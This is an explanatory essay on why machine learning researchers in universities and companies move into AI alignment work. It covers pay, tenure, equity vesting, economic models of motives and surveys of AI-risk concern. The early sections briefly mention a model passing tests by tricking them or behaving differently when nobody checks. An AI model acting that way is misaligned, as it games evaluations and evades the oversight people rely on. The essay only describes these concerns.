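# Why academic and industry machine learning researchers move into AI alignment, and how their motives differ

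## The two groups and the ways they enter alignment research

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers and users intend. Alignment research is the technical work on that problem, including cases where a system is more capable than the people overseeing it. It is part of AI safety research, which also covers robustness (whether a system works reliably on unfamiliar inputs), evaluating dangerous abilities and preventing misuse. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more capable and has no specific safety aim.

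Many alignment researchers came from other areas of machine learning, some from university posts and others from company jobs. Universities and companies differ in what they pay, how they judge work and how much freedom they give researchers, so people probably move into alignment in different ways from each. It is harder to establish whether their motives also differ.

Capabilities and alignment researchers have different goals when they study the same system. If a model writes software, for example, a capabilities researcher wants it to pass more tests. An alignment researcher wants to know whether it passes them by solving the problem or by tricking the test, and whether it would behave the same way when nobody was checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes two such asymmetries. Mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment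 research has to give evidence about what a system will not do, even when someone pushes it. Mainstream research also improves average performance, while alignment research has to put a limit on the worst case, so someone trained to raise averages has to learn a different standard of proof.

Alignment and capabilities research overlap in practice. Ngo's *Defining alignment research* lists methods that serve both. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers and makes it both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks. Ngo adds that most machine learning research belongs to neither category, because it improves performance on some narrow task and is unlikely to generalise far. A researcher who leaves medical imaging for alignment was probably never doing the kind of capabilities research that worries people.

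The word "alignment" has also come to mean different things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three meanings in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*: that a system reliably does the tasks people give it, that its use does not create or worsen harmful social trends, and that it does not pursue goals of its own that could lead to humans losing control. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in work on the third meaning, and other researchers adopted it later. These aims can conflict. For example, reducing how often a model makes false statements improves its reliability, but someone worried about loss of control may object that this makes the system more competent without making it safer.

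This makes newcomers hard to count. A professor who has spent years on factual errors in language models could become an alignment researcher just by relabeling the work. A commenter on *Defining alignment research* prefers to count work as alignment research if the researcher's goals are primarily about making AIs aligned. That rule is reasonable for many purposes, but a study of motives that used it would assume part of what it is trying to find out. Classifying work by its content avoids this problem but leaves some cases doubtful.

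### What universities reward

An academic researcher is a professor, postdoc or graduate student whose main post is at a university. The main career goal for professors is tenure. *Tenure*, a page from the American Association of University Professors, defines it as an indefinite appointment that the university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency. In the United States a professor first serves a probationary period, which the 1940 statement of principles behind the modern system normally limits to seven years, according to Academe Blog's *Academic Due Process for Non-Tenure-Track Full-Time Faculty Members* (2015). Colleagues then weigh the candidate's publications, grants and record with students.

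The clock matters for a change of topic. An assistant professor who turns to alignment in the fourth year has about three years to build a new record, in front of colleagues who may not take the subject seriously. Until quite recently most academics regarded it as "very fringe", the Montreal professor David Krueger told the online publication Transformer for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*; the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic". Tenure removes most of that risk but not the need for money. Federal agencies have little appetite for alignment research, Transformer reports, and much of the funding comes from donors connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the gravest risks to humanity. (Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of them.)

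Academic pay is respectable but flat. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* gives 2025 medians, for nine months' work in US departments, of $131,032 for assistant professors and $203,943 for full professors. A postdoc gets $66,504. *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (2020) reports that participants in a 2019 workshop, discussing why AI researchers leave universities, put salary first, followed by grant writing on top of heavy teaching, and then the obstacles universities put in the way of advising companies. This list reflects the participants' opinions and is not a measurement.

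Doctoral students are in a different position from professors. They have no tenure to protect or fall back on, and they depend on an adviser for more than supervision. Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking How We Discuss the Guidance of Student Researchers in Computing*, explains that the adviser controls graduation by approving the thesis. Often the same professor is also the student's manager, who finds the money to hire the student as a research assistant and sets tasks the student must do to keep the job. A student who wants to work on alignment but whose adviser does not may have to find both a new supervisor and a new source of income.

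Most people who earned US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024 probably worked on projects for which somebody else had raised the money. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*, 57.7 percent had lived mainly on research assistantships, traineeships and similar posts. Only 14.9 percent had relied mainly on fellowships, scholarships or dissertation grants, which usually leave more room to choose a topic. These figures are a rough guide because the categories are broad, and some traineeships also allow quite a lot of freedom.

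Students do have some advantages. A first-year student has no reputation in another field to lose. Students can also influence what professors study. Transformer describes academics in language processing who took up mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network do, partly because students wanted advisers for it. Few students can plan on a professorship. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that North American departments awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, while the number of assistant professors fell 6.6 percent in the departments it tracks over time. Wilson notes that computing doctorates commonly lead to industry jobs. A student's choice of thesis topic therefore often also affects their job prospects at companies.

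### What companies reward

An industry researcher is a researcher or engineer employed mainly by a company. Industry pay is much higher than academic pay. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offers a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000 plus equity in its job advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, and a copy of the advert on a job board gives $350,000 to $500,000. Equity can be worth far more than salary. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reports that average for roughly 4,000 employees in 2025 at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives an overall pay range of about $50,000 for a postdoc to more than $30 million for a star at a leading company, though these are rough figures based partly on news reports.

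Companies usually give employees shares in instalments. Unvested equity is stock that the company has promised but that employees lose if they leave before a set date. It ties a researcher to an employer, not a topic, so someone can move to the same company's alignment team without losing any of it. Competition for staff has made it easier to switch companies. Quartz reported that OpenAI dropped a rule that made new employees wait six months before their stock began to vest, and *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reported that Meta's offers to recruits included compensation for the equity they gave up elsewhere. A university can't match that, and most nonprofits presumably can't either, so unvested shares should matter most to people who want to leave industry altogether.

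Company researchers have less say over their topic than tenured professors do. The Anthropic advert lists fields such as AI control, which means keeping a system from doing harm even if it is unsafe, and describes staff as a "single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts". It asks for people who prefer fast collaborative projects to long solo ones. Managers can also reorganise teams, which can change a researcher's priorities without the researcher's choice. For example, Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety left.

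In return, the company offers computing power and access to its own models. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and the company that builds it usually limits access to its inner workings. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on such systems. This is somewhat overstated, since some company employees report having hardly more access than academics. Publication is also less certain in industry. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before release, and that the prospect of a refusal affected which projects people took on. This is a real drawback for anyone who hopes to return to a university, where publications count for so much.

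### Four ways to move

A mover is a machine learning researcher who changes main topic to alignment, with or without changing employer. There are four routes.

The least disruptive way to enter alignment research is to change topic without changing jobs. This suits tenured professors best because they can redirect their own time without asking anyone, though commitments to current grants and students may keep them on their old subject for a year or two. Students can also change topic if their adviser agrees.

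Researchers who transfer to alignment work within their company keep their salary, shares and model access. But the company needs an alignment team with a vacancy, and many companies that employ machine learning researchers have no alignment team.

Some researchers change employers within their sector. For example, a new PhD graduate takes a postdoc in a university group that works on alignment, or an engineer leaves one company for another with a larger safety effort.

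Others move between universities and companies, in either direction. Independent nonprofits complicate this route because they fit neither group. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists them alongside companies and universities as places with jobs. They attract people who want academic freedom and a faster pace of work.

Qualifications influence which route people take. 80,000 Hours says that the vast majority of research leads, who propose projects and set direction, have a doctorate. It says a strong software engineer could apply immediately for a supporting role in experimental work. Theoretical work has fewer supporting roles, and most are probably in universities. An engineer at a company and a doctoral student in mathematics may therefore have quite different roles open to them, even if the same argument persuaded both to enter the field.

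The routes also appear in different records. Employment records show a change of employer but miss a professor who changes subject without changing jobs. Publications show the professor's new subject, but may not show a transfer to a new team at a company for years if that team's work stays internal. A change of job also isn't always a move into alignment, since a professor who already works on alignment may join a company to continue the same work.

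### People with two employers

A researcher with a dual appointment holds a company post while also working at a university or on leave from one. Boaz Barak is a computer science professor at Harvard and a member of OpenAI's technical staff, where he works on alignment and safety. Cohen (2026) reported in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is taking leave from the University of Toronto for a safety post at OpenAI. Such arrangements were growing well before the current boom. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019) found that professors who once gave companies a day a week were now splitting their time evenly, or spending four days at the company and one at the university, often with no end date.

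The four-day person belongs to industry by main post, although the university's website still says "professor". In *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of big technology companies in language-processing research, annotators were told to mark such people "DUAL" and sort them out later. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, labelled a whole paper "industry" if even one author had a company affiliation. That rule captured 27.65 percent of 58,687 papers, but only 2.68 percent of the total came from industry authors alone, so about nine in ten of their industry papers were not purely industry work. The rule suits their purpose of finding conflicts of interest, but it would be a poor way to compare what two groups of people choose to study.

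The university-company combination is rare across science, at no more than 4.6 percent in any discipline in an earlier study that Bosten and Kleinberg cite, but a few prominent people can still distort a small sample. Dual appointments are also less risky than resigning. A professor on leave can try a company for a year and return to a tenured post, so the decision is weaker evidence of how strong the person's reasons are than a resignation would be.

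### Motive, constraint and trigger

A motive is what the researcher wants from the move, such as lower risk to humanity, interesting problems, status or money. A constraint is a condition of the job that makes moving easier or harder. A trigger is the event after which the researcher moves.

Suppose an engineer at a large company has worried for two years that AI systems could escape human control. That worry is her motive for moving into alignment research. Her constraint is a block of unvested shares she doesn't want to lose. The trigger is a vacancy on the company's alignment team, and she transfers within a month of its opening. An observer with her employment record might attribute the whole decision to the vacancy, while she would probably talk about the worry if asked a year later.

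A professor with the same worry has no shares to lose but needs funding, and so may move when a donor announces a call for proposals. Researchers with the same motive can thus respond to different triggers. The reverse also happens, as when a striking new model alarms one researcher and fascinates another. A difference in triggers is therefore weak evidence of a difference in motives unless the researchers' constraints are also known.

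No published study appears to have followed academic and industry researchers as they moved into alignment and compared the two groups directly. We therefore have to use the existing evidence to answer two narrower questions: whether the groups respond to different triggers, and whether they end up pursuing different lines of research within alignment. Their research could differ even if everyone wanted the same thing, because a researcher who can't see inside a frontier model can't choose work that depends on doing so.

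## What studies of scientists' motives predict

Economists were studying how scientists choose between universities and companies long before AI alignment was a career. They have asked thousands of scientists in both sectors the same questions, and in some cases have followed the same people from graduate school into jobs. Hardly any of this research concerns AI, and one of the largest surveys dates from 2003. The results still give some idea of what to expect from machine learning researchers, though a preference for freedom or money doesn't show what someone thinks about AI risk.

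### The price of choosing a topic

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, base their case for paying universities to do basic research on who decides what a scientist works on. In their model, a university commits to leaving that decision to the scientist, while a company's owner can and will make it. Scientists value the freedom, so a company has to pay them extra to give it up. The more usual case for paying universities is that companies do too little basic research because they can't capture the full value of a basic discovery.

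An idea in the model passes through several stages and earns money only if every stage succeeds. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which moves the idea forward with probability p, or an alternative one, which may be more enjoyable or prestigious but does nothing for the idea. Nobody knows beforehand which approach the scientist will prefer, but the probability that it will be the practical one is α. A scientist who is always free to choose will work for a wage R, the pay available in another profession (the paper's example is driving a taxi). A scientist whose manager imposes the less attractive approach is worse off by z. A university lets the scientist choose, so it pays R and gets useful work with probability α. A company always orders the practical approach, which the scientist will dislike with probability 1 − α, so it has to pay R + (1 − α)z.

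If Π is the value of getting through the current stage, the university's expected return from a single scientist is αpΠ − R, and the company's is pΠ − R − (1 − α)z. The company's return is higher by (1 − α)(pΠ − z), so directing scientists is worthwhile when the expected gain from useful work, pΠ, exceeds z, the cost of making them do something they would rather not do.

Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that needs ten successful stages and would then be worth $10 billion. At the last stage, wages hardly matter compared with the drug's value. At the first stage, the chance that all the later stages succeed may be only one in a thousand, so success at that stage is worth about $10 million, and it matters much more whether a scientist costs $100,000 or $200,000 a year. Early research therefore tends to belong in universities and late research in companies.

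For someone considering alignment work, the important quantity is z, how much they lose by letting a manager choose their problems. That loss is very small for an engineer who already wants to work on the problems a company's alignment team has chosen, but large for a researcher who thinks they are the wrong problems. We should therefore expect who joins a company to depend partly on who agrees with its research agenda, even among people who are equally worried about AI.

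Aghion and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Stern of the job market for recent biology PhDs as evidence for the wage premium. Comparing salaries across jobs would be misleading because companies that let their staff do more science may also hire better scientists and pay them more, so Stern compared the different offers that the same person received. Jobs that promised some freedom to pursue one's own research or that encouraged publication paid substantially less.

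Scientists vary widely around this average. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work how they would trade publishing against pay. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but more than a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who thought themselves very able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They also wanted higher pay even when they could publish, so a company can't count on hiring them cheaply by allowing it.

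People also want to publish for different reasons. In Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence*, 1,400 junior life scientists gave the lowest salaries they would accept for company jobs that differed only in their publishing rules. Some valued papers as a way to advance science, others as a way to advance their careers, and a few seemed to regard publishing as a burden. These reasons affected how much less they would accept for a job that let them publish. *The Price of Silence* suggests that someone who accepts less money now because papers will raise their future pay may soon demand a raise or leave. An alignment researcher who takes a pay cut in order to publish could likewise be committed to open safety research or investing in their next job.

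Some company employees also sacrifice pay. *Can Technology Startups Hire Talented Early Employees?* finds that people who join start-ups earn about 17 percent less, and that the gap is widest for the most able and persists through their early careers. Most plausibly, they accept lower pay in return for other things they like about start-ups. So a researcher who chooses a company over a university isn't necessarily doing it for the money.

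### What scientists in each sector want

*Twins or Strangers?* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2010) is the most direct comparison of the two sectors. It uses a US National Science Foundation survey from October 2003, limited to the 5,018 respondents who had science doctorates and were active in research. Of these, 3,187 worked at universities or medical schools and 1,831 at companies.

| | Universities | Companies |
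|---|---|---|
| Rate independence "very important" in a job | 81% | 61% |
| "Very satisfied" with their independence | 78% | 51% |
| Mainly do basic research | 70% | 6% |
| Published at least one paper in five years | 92% | 62% |
| Average basic salary | $81,326 | $106,081 |

University scientists are more likely than company scientists to call independence "very important", by twenty percentage points. That gap is meaningful, but most company scientists also value independence highly. Two scientists picked at random, one from each sector, would agree on whether it is "very important" about 57 percent of the time. The gap changed little when Sauermann and Stephan accounted for the type of research people did, so it doesn't exist only because basic researchers like freedom and universities employ more of them.

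The trade-off between pay and freedom is harder to find when comparing different scientists. Those with higher salaries were no less satisfied with their independence, and in some comparisons were slightly more satisfied. Sauermann and Stephan explain that tenure-track professors and managers tend to have plenty of both, while other scientists have little of either. University researchers off the tenure track reported much less independence than their tenured colleagues. These findings don't contradict Stern, who compared offers to the same person, but most careers don't seem to fit the idea that academics chose freedom and company scientists chose money.

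These numbers may not apply directly to machine learning, because the sample consists of life and physical scientists, and the list of fields includes mathematics but not computer science. Academics may also say they care about independence because they feel they are supposed to, which would exaggerate the gap.

The survey also can't show where the difference in preferences came from. People who care about freedom may choose universities (selection), or the job may change what people care about (socialisation). In a later version of the work, *A multidimensional view of industrial and academic science* (2011), Sauermann and Stephan suggest that scientists with less freedom may come to care less about it, while a high salary may make money more important to them. If an engineer says after eight years at a company that she doesn't mind being told what to work on, she may have felt that way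 as a student, or she may have got used to it.

To separate the two, researchers have to question people before they take either kind of job. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed more than 400 PhD students at three universities. The students who preferred industry already cared less about independence and publishing, and more about salary and access to resources. In AI, computing power is now an important resource. Some of the difference in motives between the sectors therefore exists before anyone joins a company.

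Students' preferences can change, though. BioTechniques' *The real reasons PhDs are leaving academia* describes another survey by Roach and Sauermann, of 854 doctoral students at 39 US universities. In 2010, 80 percent were interested in an academic research career. Three years later, 55 percent still were, and another 5 percent had become interested. Roach and Sauermann asked students to disregard the job market, so pessimism about vacancies shouldn't explain the drop, although students probably couldn't disregard it entirely. Many researchers who later joined companies may have started their doctorates with an academic's preferences.

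The best evidence for selection is a preliminary draft, *Academia or Industry?* by Roach and Sauermann (2024). They surveyed more than 3,000 science and engineering PhD students, then surveyed them again once they had full-time jobs. The preferences they stated as students predicted whether they went to industry or became tenure-track professors, but their ability did not. Among those who stayed in universities, ability strongly predicted who got a tenure-track post. If AI is similar, company researchers are not mainly people who failed to become professors. But AI companies pay far more than most employers of scientists, which could draw in people whose preferences would otherwise have kept them in a university.

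### Where new AI PhDs go

The AI figures record what people did and say nothing about why. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from the university's institute for human-centred AI, tracks the first jobs of people who earn AI doctorates in the United States and Canada. In 2010 they split almost evenly, with 76 going to industry and 72 to academia. By 2022 it was 280 against 79. Then the pattern changed:

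| First job | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 278 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 103 | 145 |
| All, including government | 362 | 388 | 442 |

Industry's share fell from 77 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2024. These percentages leave out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other situation. With them included, industry's share was about 63 percent in 2024. The number of graduates going into industry hardly changed, although the chapter's highlights call the share "flat". Of the 80 additional graduates in 2024 compared with 2022, 66 went to academia, 8 to industry and 6 to government.

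Stanford HAI argues that the figures challenge the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. They do so for new graduates, but they count only first jobs, so they can't show whether established professors are leaving. The charts also don't separate postdocs from permanent posts, and a postdoc may well join a company two years later. Sauermann and Stephan left postdocs out of their comparison for this reason.

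The change could reflect renewed interest in academic work or a limit on how many new PhDs companies hire. The limit seems more likely, because the industry count stays near 280 while the number of graduates grows, but the figures are consistent with both explanations. Telling them apart would require knowing how many of the 145 had applied to a company or turned down an offer from one.

Most of these graduates presumably chose without alignment in mind, which makes them a useful baseline. The problems with university jobs raised at the 2019 workshop, above all low salaries, would push out even a researcher who had never thought about AI risk. A professor who leaves for a company's alignment team may therefore be leaving partly for the same reasons that other professors leave for companies.

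### A model of the decision to move

A simple model can separate the ordinary reasons from concern about AI. Suppose a researcher moves into alignment when

pv + a > c.

Here p is the researcher's own estimate of the probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe unless more people work on alignment. It is unrelated to the p in Aghion and colleagues' model. The value v is how much money the researcher would give up to work on the problem if that catastrophe were otherwise certain. The term a covers everything else attractive about the new work, such as better pay or more interesting problems, and c is the cost of moving.

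Four hypothetical people have identical concerns. All the numbers that follow are invented. Each person thinks the probability is 10 percent and would give up $1 million if certain, so pv is $100,000. For simplicity, a is zero for all four.

| Researcher | Cost of moving now | Event that lowers it | Cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | $150,000 | A grant pays for students on the new topic | $60,000 |
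| Doctoral student | $130,000 | A professor in the department takes alignment students | $30,000 |
| Company researcher who could transfer internally | No post to move to | The alignment team advertises a vacancy | $20,000 |
| Company researcher who would have to leave | $340,000 | Her last shares vest in two years | $40,000 |

The professor's main cost is supporting a research group whose existing grants won't cover work on a new subject. The student would lose a year or more of progress. The last researcher's company has no alignment team, so to move she would have to resign and lose $300,000 in unvested shares, on top of $40,000 in other costs. Her shares vest in blocks of $75,000 every six months. After eighteen months, moving would still cost her $115,000, so she stays for the final block.

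In this example, all four researchers have the same motives, and none of them moves today. Later, one moves after getting a grant, one after getting a new adviser, one when a job opens and one when their stock vests. An interviewer who asked only what had prompted the move might wrongly conclude that academics are motivated by funding and supervision, and company researchers by jobs and money.

Suppose instead that a new frontier model appears today and convinces all four that the probability is 20 percent, which makes pv $200,000. The professor and the student move immediately, without waiting for a grant or an adviser. The researcher who could transfer is just as alarmed but still has no vacancy to move into. The one with unvested shares moves after a year, when her remaining cost has fallen to $190,000. The model seems to have prompted only the academics to move, although all four changed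 their estimates by the same amount.

Early access can disappear from the record in the same way. Suppose the researcher with unvested shares sees the model today, six months before its public release, while the professor and the student see it at the release and move then. She still moves after a year, so she is the last to move even though she was the first to be convinced. The order in which people move is therefore a bad guide to who became worried first.

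A move does show something about the strength of a motive. If she resigned today and forfeited all her shares, pv + a would have to be more than $340,000. For a colleague who takes an internal vacancy, it only has to be more than $20,000. The colleague may care just as much, but we can't tell from the transfer. If a company offers the professor benefits worth $200,000 to join its alignment team, a alone is greater than the $150,000 cost, and the professor would accept even if p were zero.

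The main flaw in this model is that it treats people's beliefs about AI risk as separate from what they stand to lose. Someone with a lot of unvested stock has a reason to persuade herself that the risk is small, and a professor whose grant depends on AI risk has a reason to think it is large. Many of the drawbacks of moving are also hard to put in dollars, like the embarrassment of telling colleagues that one now works on something they consider silly. People don't do this sum in their heads either, but they do put off moves when they have a lot to lose.

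### What selection, constraint and exposure predict

There are three main explanations for a difference between academic and industry movers. Each puts the difference in another part of the model.

Selection means that different kinds of people choose each sector, so *v*, *p* or the things that count towards *a* differ before anyone considers alignment. If the economics studies carry over, academics who move into alignment should talk more about independence and open publication, and company researchers who move should talk more about pay and resources. This difference should already be visible among students who haven't yet taken a job, and it should persist if moving becomes easier or harder. Even with the same computing power and models, academics should be more likely to pick problems far from any product.

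The economic studies don't predict which sector worries more about AI, because they measure preferences for freedom, money and publishing, not beliefs about catastrophe. Worried researchers might avoid companies that build powerful systems, or they might join them to make the systems safer.

Socialisation would also produce different motives, but the difference should grow with time in the job. New company hires should have motives similar to those of the students they just left, while people with ten years in a company should not. A survey that compares senior professors with senior engineers can't distinguish socialisation from selection.

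If constraints explain the difference between academic and industry researchers, the two groups want the same things but face different obstacles to moving. They should give similar reasons for moving but move at different times. Academic moves should cluster around grant calls and the arrival of new supervisors, and industry moves around vacancies and the dates when stock vests. When a constraint is removed, the people who faced it should start to move at rates closer to everyone else's. There should also be large differences within each sector. A doctoral student with no funding of her own may behave more like an engineer waiting for a vacancy than like a tenured professor, in which case an average for academics would describe neither the student nor the professor.

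Under the exposure explanation, company researchers see frontier models earlier, so their estimate of p changes first. That estimate might fall, since a close look at a system can be reassuring. If the explanation is right, a gap in beliefs should open before a model's release and narrow once academics can use the model. The gap should also exist inside companies, between staff who work with the newest models and staff who don't. Exposure can explain little about employees who have hardly more access than academics. As the early-access example showed, testing the explanation requires knowing when people changed their minds, and employment dates don't show that.

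For most individuals, all of these explanations are probably true at once. Professors with part-time company posts are a helpful test case because they chose academic careers and kept their tenure, but some of them see what company staff see. If exposure matters most, they should become worried at about the same time as their company colleagues. If selection matters most, their reasons for moving should still resemble those of other professors.

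## Surveys that compare academic and industry researchers

Unlike the economists' surveys, surveys of AI researchers cover AI directly, but few of them separate university researchers from company researchers. Those that do mostly measure how worried people are about AI, and a worried researcher may not intend to change topic. In one small survey, people already interested in AI safety described what would help them, which is more relevant to the decision to move.

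### What people interested in AI safety asked for

AI Safety Support, an organisation that advised people on entering the field, ran this survey in early 2021. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, splits the answers by sector. Academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews and ideas for research problems, and industry respondents in jobs, internships, fellowships and "signaling value", which presumably means credentials that would impress an employer. Industry respondents were also more concerned about funding, which surprised the post's author.

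These answers are consistent with the two groups facing different constraints, since an engineer whose company has no alignment team has to change employers to do this work, unlike a professor. That makes the funding result less surprising, because an engineer who leaves to do independent research has to replace a whole salary. But selection could also explain why academics ask for problems and industry researchers ask for jobs. The kind of help people ask for doesn't show why they want it, since someone may want an alignment job because they fear a catastrophe or because they are bored with online advertising.

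The post compares 38 industry respondents with 27 academics on the question "What information are you missing?", and 89 with 31 on "What would help you?" The funding result may come from another question, about why people weren't working on AI safety, but the post doesn't list group sizes for that question.

Chance matters a lot in groups this small. If a proportion p₁ of the n₁ people in one group give an answer, and p₂ of the n₂ people in the other, the margin of error on the difference at the usual 95 percent level is

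1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

For groups of 89 and 31, with both proportions near 50 percent, the square root is about 0.104, so the difference between the sectors has a margin of about 0.204, or 20 percentage points either way. If 60 percent of the academics and 45 percent of the industry respondents wanted a reading list, for example, the real figure could be anywhere from 35 points higher among academics to 5 points lower. For the groups of 38 and 27, the margin is about 25 points.

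Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 31 academics. Even if a million company employees had answered, the margin of error would still be almost 18 percentage points. Comparing many answers also makes false positives more likely. Someone who checks ten unrelated answers has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference when no real difference exists.

The formula also assumes random samples, but the respondents chose to take part. A commenter who had worked on the survey wrote that AI Safety Support spread it as widely as possible, and estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The commenter also recalled that somewhere between 20 and 70 percent of respondents wanted help that they didn't know already existed, so a request for a reading list may only show that someone hadn't found the existing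 ones. Because the survey was open to anyone interested, its industry group may include programmers who had never done machine learning research.

The two groups may also have been at different stages. People tend to want reading lists when they start and jobs once they have decided. The same post covers 61 people who took AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. The vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, and only two planned to seek funding. If more of AI Safety Support's industry respondents had already done the reading, part of the difference between the sectors would come from how far along the respondents were.

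### Which sector is more worried

The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* has a much better sample. AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 of them answered at least some questions. It deliberately kept the topic out of its invitations, so worry about AI should have had less influence on who replied.

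The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts defines this intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents also estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median was 5 percent. Others estimated the probability that this would happen because humans failed to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent.

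Those last two medians can't both be right for the same group of people, because a catastrophe with a particular cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. AI Impacts suggests that the gap could be noise, since different random subsets answered each question, or that the more detailed scenario could have seemed more believable. Wording may also affect comparisons with other surveys. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019, and AI Impacts reports that a question similar but not identical to its own gave a median of 2 percent.

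AI Impacts didn't split its results by sector, but it made the anonymised answers public. The post that analysed AI Safety Support's survey also used this data, and concluded that academics were significantly more concerned about existential risk, while industry researchers were significantly more concerned about humans being unable to control AI. But Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, concluded from the post's charts that industry researchers were more worried on both questions.

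In both readings, industry researchers are more worried than academics about control, and the readings conflict only on the other question. They might be describing different questions, since "existential risk" in the post could refer to the question about extinction, while Gates refers to the one about extremely bad outcomes. But a mistake in one of them seems more likely, because Gates lists four of the post's charts comparing research fields and three comparing career stages, but only two comparing sectors, on extremely bad outcomes and on control. If that list is complete, the post had no sector chart about extinction for Gates to summarise. Gates didn't check the post's results independently. Recounting the public data could settle the matter, but until someone does, the 2022 survey can't be used to tell which sector expects worse outcomes overall.

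The result on control is also weaker than the word "significantly" suggests. The post's error bars show one standard error, so when two bars of equal length just fail to touch, the difference is about 1.4 times its own standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 16 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff for significance. The charts also show only how many people gave a probability of at least 5 percent, so they don't distinguish an answer of 5 percent from one of 90 percent.

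The post also reported that researchers who had been undergraduates in North America gave higher probabilities of a bad outcome than those who had studied in Europe or Asia. But when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents, people who had studied in Asia gave higher median risks than respondents as a whole, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Opinions may have changed, or the questions may differ slightly, but a sector difference from the smaller survey could disappear just as easily. The post also didn't adjust for experience. Researchers with five years' experience or less were more worried, so a sector with more junior staff would look more worried for that reason alone.

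In 2023 the median researcher in both universities and companies put the risk of extinction or a similar outcome from AI at 5 percent or more. Typical researchers in both sectors therefore took the risk to be more than negligible, though these figures don't show which sector's median was higher. Gates, who had also interviewed 97 AI researchers, found no big difference between the sectors in how researchers judged the main arguments for AI risk.

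The timing of the two surveys could help test the exposure explanation. AI Impacts closed its 2022 survey on August 3, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and ran the next one in October 2023. If early access made company researchers more worried than academics, that gap should have shrunk by then. Comparing the full distributions of answers by sector in both years would test this only roughly, because many company researchers who publish at these conferences have never worked on a frontier model.

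### Newer surveys

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, separates academics, industry researchers and engineers, and AI safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for five of the statements:

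| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

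Industry respondents were a little more likely than academics to think people overstate the risks, but less likely to think safety work wastes time. The sample is too small to support an explanation for this pattern, such as that companies see the practical benefits of safety work.

Field's industry column probably records the opinions of 14 people. Field gives the industry share as 16.3 percent, which would be 18 people out of 111, but the four career shares (66.3, 16.3, 9.3 and 8.1 percent) exactly match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86. Fourteen whole-number ratings could also produce every industry average. The academic averages fit 55 people and the safety researchers' averages fit seven.

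The margin of error on a difference between the academic and industry groups is 0.6 to 0.8 points, given that one group has 14 people and the other 55, and given the spread of ratings Field reports. The largest gap between the groups on any of the nine statements is 0.43 points. Field's data are therefore compatible with no difference between the sectors, or with a moderate difference in either direction.

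Safety researchers differed much more from both groups. On whether people overstate catastrophic risks, they scored 1.7 points lower than academics and 2 points lower than industry researchers, well outside the margin of error even for seven people. But most of them had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that also supported Field's study, so they may not be typical of safety researchers. They may have become worried before or after they joined the field. The gap still suggests that whether someone works on safety is a better guide to their beliefs than whether they work at a university.

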